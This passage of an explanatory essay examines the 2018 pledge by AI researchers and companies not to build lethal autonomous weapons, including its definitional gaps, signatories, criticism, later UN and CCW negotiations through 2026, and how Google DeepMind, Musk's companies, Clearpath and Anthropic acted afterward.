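Other weapons are harder to classify. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over an area until it detects a radar, then attacks without human approval. Paul Scharre pointed out in the podcast that it does not target people, although anyone standing beside the radar will probably die. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship missile that flew a search pattern to find and attack a Soviet ship, though it might have hit a different ship. Neither weapon targets people, but both do more than defend against other weapons. FLI has since used a wider definition. Its *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024)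 says autonomous weapons "select and apply force to targets without human control", with no mention of persons or killing. That definition covers the Harpy and, on its face, the missile-defense system too. Governments have not agreed on a definition, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

The pledge also lacks the 2015 letter's phrase "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes, whose organization Article 36 introduced the term, said in the podcast that a person who presses a button because a screen prompts them to, without understanding the situation, is in the loop but not in control. Conn's definition requires only that a person make the final decision, so an arms maker could satisfy it with an inattentive operator who approves every target.

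The pledge's largest gap is general-purpose AI because, as Walsh had warned in 2015, civilian software needs little change to be used in a weapon. Suppose an army buys software that recognizes people on video and later builds it into a weapon that fires on its own. The company that sold the software did not participate in developing the weapon, but it may have supported that development. The signatories do not explain whether "support" requires knowing what the customer intends.

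This was a practical question in 2018 because Google had been helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, a program to analyze drone footage automatically. After its employees protested, Google had decided not to renew the contract. Asaro called this kind of analysis the first step toward drones that recognize targets by themselves. But Defense One's *Google DeepMind Researchers Join Pledge Not to Work in Lethal AI* (2018) noted that the pledge would not stop DeepMind from working for the military, or even from applying its neural networks to classifying images. Walsh did not object to military AI as such, and gave clearing minefields and telling combatants from civilians as good uses. The company Lucid, a signatory, went further than the pledge required. In a statement that Conn published in *About the LAWS Pledge* (2018), it declared that it would not allow any AI it creates to be used in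 weaponry.

Nobody checks whether signatories keep the pledge, which has no provision for monitoring, no penalty for breaking it, and no end date. It also does not cover changes in a company's ownership or cases where an employer that never signed assigns a signatory to a weapons project.

### Who signed, and as what

By Conn's count, 2,400 people in 90 countries had signed at the launch, along with more than 160 companies and other organizations in 36 countries. Other counts differ mainly because people kept signing. WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*, an NPR story, gives more than 170 organizations, and TechRadar's *Elon Musk and fellow tech giants pledge to only use AI* gives 172. By the end of July, FLI's podcast reported over 220 organizations and 2,800 individuals. Australian Defence Magazine gives 150 companies, a figure that may come from an early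 draft of the press release, since the rest of its article follows the release closely.

Some journalists confused the figures. Defense One wrote of 2,400 people "at" more than 160 companies, as if the individuals all worked for the organizations, and BetaKit applied the organizations' count of 36 countries to the researchers. In late August, DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) referred to nearly 300 organizations. That looks too high, since the list under the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* has only about 260 entries, and two companies take up two entries each while another entry reads only "founder". FLI now counts 5,218 signatures.

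The organizations that signed included University College London, the XPRIZE Foundation, the European Association for AI and FLI itself. The Sisters of St. Francis, Canadian Unitarians for Social Justice and a firm of architects also signed, though they were unlikely to build lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge meant more coming from DeepMind and from Clearpath Robotics, which Asaro described as the largest supplier of robots to the Canadian military.

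DeepMind's parent company, Google, is not on the list of organizations that signed. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, signed as an individual, as did Jay Yagnik, a vice president of Google AI, and many Google engineers. Their signatures don't commit Google, although the company had published its own promise in June not to develop AI for weapons. OpenAI, SpaceX, Tesla, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook are also missing from the list. OpenAI's name appears only in Musk's description of himself, as one of the companies he co-founded.

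Mary-Anne Williams, the Sydney roboticist, also signed the pledge, although she had worried in 2017 that a ban would leave Australia without defensive robots.

### What commentators thought it was worth

Scharre told The Verge that the pledge was unlikely to affect international policy (article reproduced in MacSurfer, 2018). He said that most governments already agreed with its main promise, and that at least 30 countries already had supervised autonomous weapons to defend against rockets and missiles. "The real debate is in the middle space", he said, and he found the press release somewhat ambiguous about it. He also saw a lack of sustained work by AI researchers to explain their concerns to policymakers.

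To illustrate the middle space, Scharre said in the podcast that a missile a human launches at a particular tank is still under human control if it searches one square kilometer for a minute, but a missile that searches 1,000 kilometers for eight hours is not. When he worked at the Pentagon, he tried to write rules for the cases in between and found it very hard. Scharre is right that the pledge doesn't help engineers with such cases. His complaint about researchers is less fair to Russell and Walsh, who had been briefing diplomats for years, than to the thousands of others who did nothing beyond signing.

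*Think Before You Pledge Not to Build Military AI*, a 2018 opinion piece in Defense One, objects that many AI researchers know too little about modern military operations. It asks whether a cruise missile that calls off its attack when it sees children near the target would be a bad thing. The pledge does not obviously forbid such a missile, because a human has chosen the target and the machine can only decide to spare it. The piece's second example is better. Iraqi and US forces drove ISIS out of Mosul with artillery and heavy bombs that wrecked the city and trapped civilians. A swarm of drones could instead have looked for rooms with armed men and no women or children, and set off a charge about as strong as a large grenade. Signatories would have to refuse to build that swarm even if it saved lives. One of them answers, on Conn's page of reasons for signing, that any such technology eventually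 falls into the hands of "rogue" actors. This is Russell's old argument about proliferation, and the disagreement should focus on it, because the swarm's merits in Mosul depend on who else gets one.

Other critics focused on who had not signed. The Outline's *AI developers promise they won't automate murder, with one notable exception* named Northrop Grumman, Boeing, General Atomics and Textron, which together held 66 percent of the US military drone market. It added that FLI had no means of enforcement, so a company that broke its promise would at worst look bad, and might accept that for a large Pentagon contract. Futurism's *Leaders Who Pledged Not To Build Autonomous Killing Machines* noted the absence of the US Defense Department, which had just set up a center for military AI, and complained that the pledge ignored AI-driven cyberattacks. The pledge does leave out cyberattacks, but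 covering them would require a different pledge.

The organizers hoped the pledge would stigmatize the weapons. Tegmark called them "as disgusting and destabilizing as bioweapons" and wanted people to treat them the same way. Wareham thought the signatories were sending governments a powerful message by not waiting for regulation. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued in the podcast that stigma can influence even countries that stay out of a treaty. Like Walsh in 2015, she cited the ban on blinding lasers. But her evidence concerns treaties between governments, and a voluntary pledge may not have the same effect.

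Scharre doubted that public pressure would work while the weapons were hypothetical. Campaigners against landmines could point to people whom the mines were maiming every day. When he told someone in the break room at CNN that some AI scientists had promised not to build killer robots, he had the impression that to many people it "just doesn't sound like a near-term problem". The *FLI July 2018 Newsletter* (2018) quotes FLI's Anthony Aguirre, who had told CNN that the signatories wanted to avoid "a dystopian future with robots flying around killing everybody", which probably reinforced that impression.

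A refusal to work can also matter without stigma if the people who refuse are hard to replace. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) argues that AI researchers have unusual bargaining power because demand for them far exceeds supply. Asaro made a similar point about the Pentagon, which could not match technology companies' salaries and got access to top researchers through contracts with those companies. In April 2018, about 50 researchers declared a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research center it ran with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon promised not to work on autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The boycotters had threatened to stop working with one institution until it met a specific demand. The pledge had almost fifty times as many individual signatories at its launch, but they made no such demand, and most were academics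 whom no arms company was trying to hire.

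## What governments and signatories did after the pledge, 2018 to 2026

Scharre had predicted that the pledge was unlikely to affect international policy, and for several years the talks in Geneva were consistent with his prediction. In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. None of the principles forbids a weapon, and because the talks required consensus, any government could block a treaty by withholding its agreement.

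### The search for a narrower ban

The organizers began to look for a policy their opponents could accept. In October 2019 Russell and Walsh published a proposal in IEEE Spectrum with five other researchers, including Scharre and the roboticist Ronald Arkin, two of the best-known critics of a ban. The group suggested a moratorium of perhaps five years on developing, deploying, transferring or using lethal autonomous weapons against people, with possible exceptions for some classes of weapon. Arkin could support a moratorium without retracting his 2015 argument that a ban was premature.

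Russell's 2022 article on his years in the campaign also describes a meeting that Tegmark held in late 2019 for supporters and opponents of a ban, and a proposal to prohibit only small antipersonnel weapons. Such a ban would still let armies build autonomous tanks, submarines and aircraft, but it would cover the weapon Russell feared most, the tiny quadcopter that one person could launch by the million. It would also be easier to write into a treaty, because inspectors can weigh a drone and measure its explosive charge, while nobody has found a way to measure meaningful human control. There is a precedent in the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states gave up explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams.

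This compromise gives up the moral argument that the pledge's signatories put first, that a machine should never decide to kill a person. That argument applies to machines of any size, but a treaty against small weapons alone would implicitly permit large ones to do so. Russell could accept the compromise more easily than most campaigners, since he had thought from the start that the danger lay in the number of weapons.

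FLI released a sequel to *Slaughterbots* shortly before the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, where a large group of states wanted to open negotiations on a treaty. The United States, Russia and India were among those that objected, and the conference agreed only that the experts should meet again in 2022. Russell wrote that year that advocacy had "yielded little progress so far". The record supports his assessment better than Walsh's more favorable claim in 2017 that the first letter had helped start the formal talks. Walsh criticized Russia's claims about AI-equipped landmines in Ukraine, and Russia banned him from the country in 2022.

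### The General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, so no country has a veto. It passed its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. A second resolution, in 2024, led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. The Assembly's disarmament committee backed a third in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5.

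These large majorities supported modest requests. None of the resolutions opened treaty negotiations, and a state could vote for more discussion while opposing any binding rule. Support in the Assembly grew firmer among states that already wanted rules. But the United States, the country with the most advanced military AI, went from voting for the first resolution to voting against the third, as did Russia on the third.

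FLI had meanwhile become a more conventional lobbying organization on this issue, with its own specialists and data. Reuters reported during the New York consultations that FLI had tracked the deployment of about 200 autonomous weapon systems in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. FLI defines autonomous weapons broadly and counts systems by what they can do, which is easier to establish than whether a human approved a particular strike.

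In September 2026 more than 70 states declared that they were willing to start negotiating a binding instrument in November. Later that month FLI sponsored a forum in New York together with the Red Cross, the UN's human rights office, The Elders (a group of former statesmen) and six governments: Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Austria and Belgium. FLI's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Nigeria's defense minister, General Christopher Musa, who wanted rules that would assure states that restraint "will not undermine their legitimate security interests". Russell had made the same appeal to self-interest to the ambassadors in 2015.

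The speakers relied heavily on a report that the CCW's expert group had just adopted. Anna Hehir, who leads FLI's work on military AI, said states had "already agreed by consensus to a draft text" and that negotiations were the clear next step. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the report a floor to build on. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), however, says the two countries heavily watered down the report. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so he had no obvious reason to play down progress towards one.

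### Geneva, November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. Seven countries (Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that it launch negotiations. By midweek, 98 states favored binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations carried on informally to get around its veto. They were working from a plan to negotiate a binding protocol, the kind of annex through which the CCW already prohibits blinding lasers. Løvold records what happened to the wording:

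| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
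| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The last version passed. The CCW's 128 members will work on an instrument under international humanitarian law, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The members did not commit to prohibiting anything, and they did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

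Russia blocked progress most visibly. Its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, a month after the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also names Israel among the opponents, but the two anonymous diplomats are the only source for the other four. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. The diplomats did not list China, which Walsh had counted among the reluctant powers in 2015.

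Officials were much happier with the outcome than campaigners were. Nakamitsu called it a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward in a press release quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

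The officials' view has some merit. The expert group's previous mandate, from 2023, was to formulate only "elements of an instrument", and now it is to draft the instrument itself. A mandate to "elaborate" can also lead to a treaty, as it did after the General Assembly told a committee in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. But that mandate specified a convention, whereas the CCW's decision does not specify what form the result will take, and any member can still refuse in 2028. Løvold slightly overstates the outcome in writing that Russia and the United States got what they had sought, since the Americans had asked for five years and optional guidelines. Still, neither country made a concession it cannot reverse.

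Tegmark, now FLI's chair, responded the same morning. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he calls the decision "an empty agreement" and blames the consensus rule. He urges frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard". This was a change of direction for FLI, which two months earlier had been asking for negotiations inside the CCW.

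Governments that lost patience with the CCW have gone outside it before, to negotiate the treaties against antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way could be stronger than anything the CCW will produce, but it would probably start without the countries whose arms race the organizers set out to prevent.

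Tegmark also says in the statement that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians". This is stronger than the claim ABC News attributes to activists, that armed drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few instances but not widely deployed. The word "Slaughterbots" also suggests the swarms of tiny face-recognizing drones in the film, which have not appeared in Ukraine or Gaza.

### Google DeepMind

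While governments argued over what to forbid, some signatories changed their minds about military work. Google is the most important case, though the pledge never bound the whole company. In its AI principles of June 2018, Google promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". This promise was much broader than the pledge because it ruled out remotely piloted weapons as well as autonomous ones. Google said at the time that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

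DeepMind's position weakened gradually. It had signed the pledge, but in 2023 Google merged it with another of its AI teams to form Google DeepMind, a larger organization that had not signed the pledge. In May 2024 about 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter, later reported by Time magazine, asking the company to end its contracts with military organizations. Google replied that it followed its principles and that its cloud contract with the Israeli government was not directed at military work relevant to weapons.

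In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles in a post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They also wrote that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other things. Google replaced the list of forbidden uses with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law.

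In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million and gave similar contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In December it made Google's Gemini the first model on a new AI platform meant to help its staff with office work such as summarizing documents.

Google reversed its policy, and Hassabis publicly endorsed the reversal, but that does not show that he or DeepMind broke the pledge. A person can believe that democracies need military AI and still refuse to help build a weapon that chooses whom to kill. A program that summarizes handbooks is not such a weapon. Showing a breach would require connecting DeepMind's work to a particular lethal autonomous weapon and settling what "support" means when the army itself adapts a general-purpose model.

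Still, the explanation is hard to reconcile with the pledge Hassabis signed in 2018, whose signatories saw competition between states as the danger and wanted norms to restrain it. In 2025 he and Manyika gave competition as a reason for removing a restraint. They did not say whether the older promise about lethal autonomous weapons still held.

### Elon Musk

Musk signed all three documents, and his companies later came closer to the work the pledge ruled out than Google did in any of these contracts. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that SpaceX and xAI, which SpaceX had bought that month, had entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop swarms of drones that follow spoken commands.

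Musk signed the pledge as an individual. SpaceX never signed it, and he founded xAI only in 2023, but he controls both companies. It would be odd to read "neither participate in nor support" as letting him have his own company do what he had promised not to do.

Whether the contest falls under the pledge depends on whether the operator or the swarm chooses the targets. If an operator names a vehicle and the drones work out how to reach it, a human has chosen the target. But a swarm that is told to clear a street and picks out the people to attack is a lethal autonomous weapon, even though a person gave the order. Software that only turns speech into flight instructions is harder to classify because it could be used in either kind of swarm. Entering the contest is therefore good evidence that Musk no longer avoids this technology, but it does not by itself prove that he broke the pledge.

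Musk's public remarks had changed as well. In November 2024 he wrote that crewed fighter jets were obsolete in the age of drones and would only get pilots killed. He was arguing for taking people out of the cockpit, which the pledge allows. In those remarks he did not explain how he would reconcile an autonomous swarm with having signed the pledge.

### Clearpath Robotics

Clearpath, the Canadian company whose co-founder was the first to sign the founders' letter, has been more consistent. In 2014, before any of FLI's campaigns, it promised not to make weaponized robots that remove humans from the decision, while continuing to sell other robots to the military. In October 2022 it joined Boston Dynamics and four other robot makers in promising not to weaponize their general-purpose mobile robots or help others do so. That promise went beyond the FLI pledge because it also ruled out robots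 that a human aims and fires by remote control.

Rockwell Automation, a maker of industrial equipment, bought Clearpath in 2023. Most of Clearpath's customers want robots for factories and laboratories, so it probably gave up less by not building autonomous weapons than a large AI company would. Its conduct is also weak evidence that the FLI pledge in particular influenced companies, because Clearpath had adopted the policy four years before signing.

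### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Tegmark issued a statement on the dispute that day, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits.

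Anthropic did not exist when FLI launched the pledge, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not cite the pledge when he explained the refusal. He wrote that today's AI systems are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. His objection would therefore lapse once the systems became reliable and the oversight adequate. The 2018 signatories had said that nobody should ever delegate the decision to kill to a machine, however well it works. Russell feared a weapon that was reliable and that anyone could buy in bulk.
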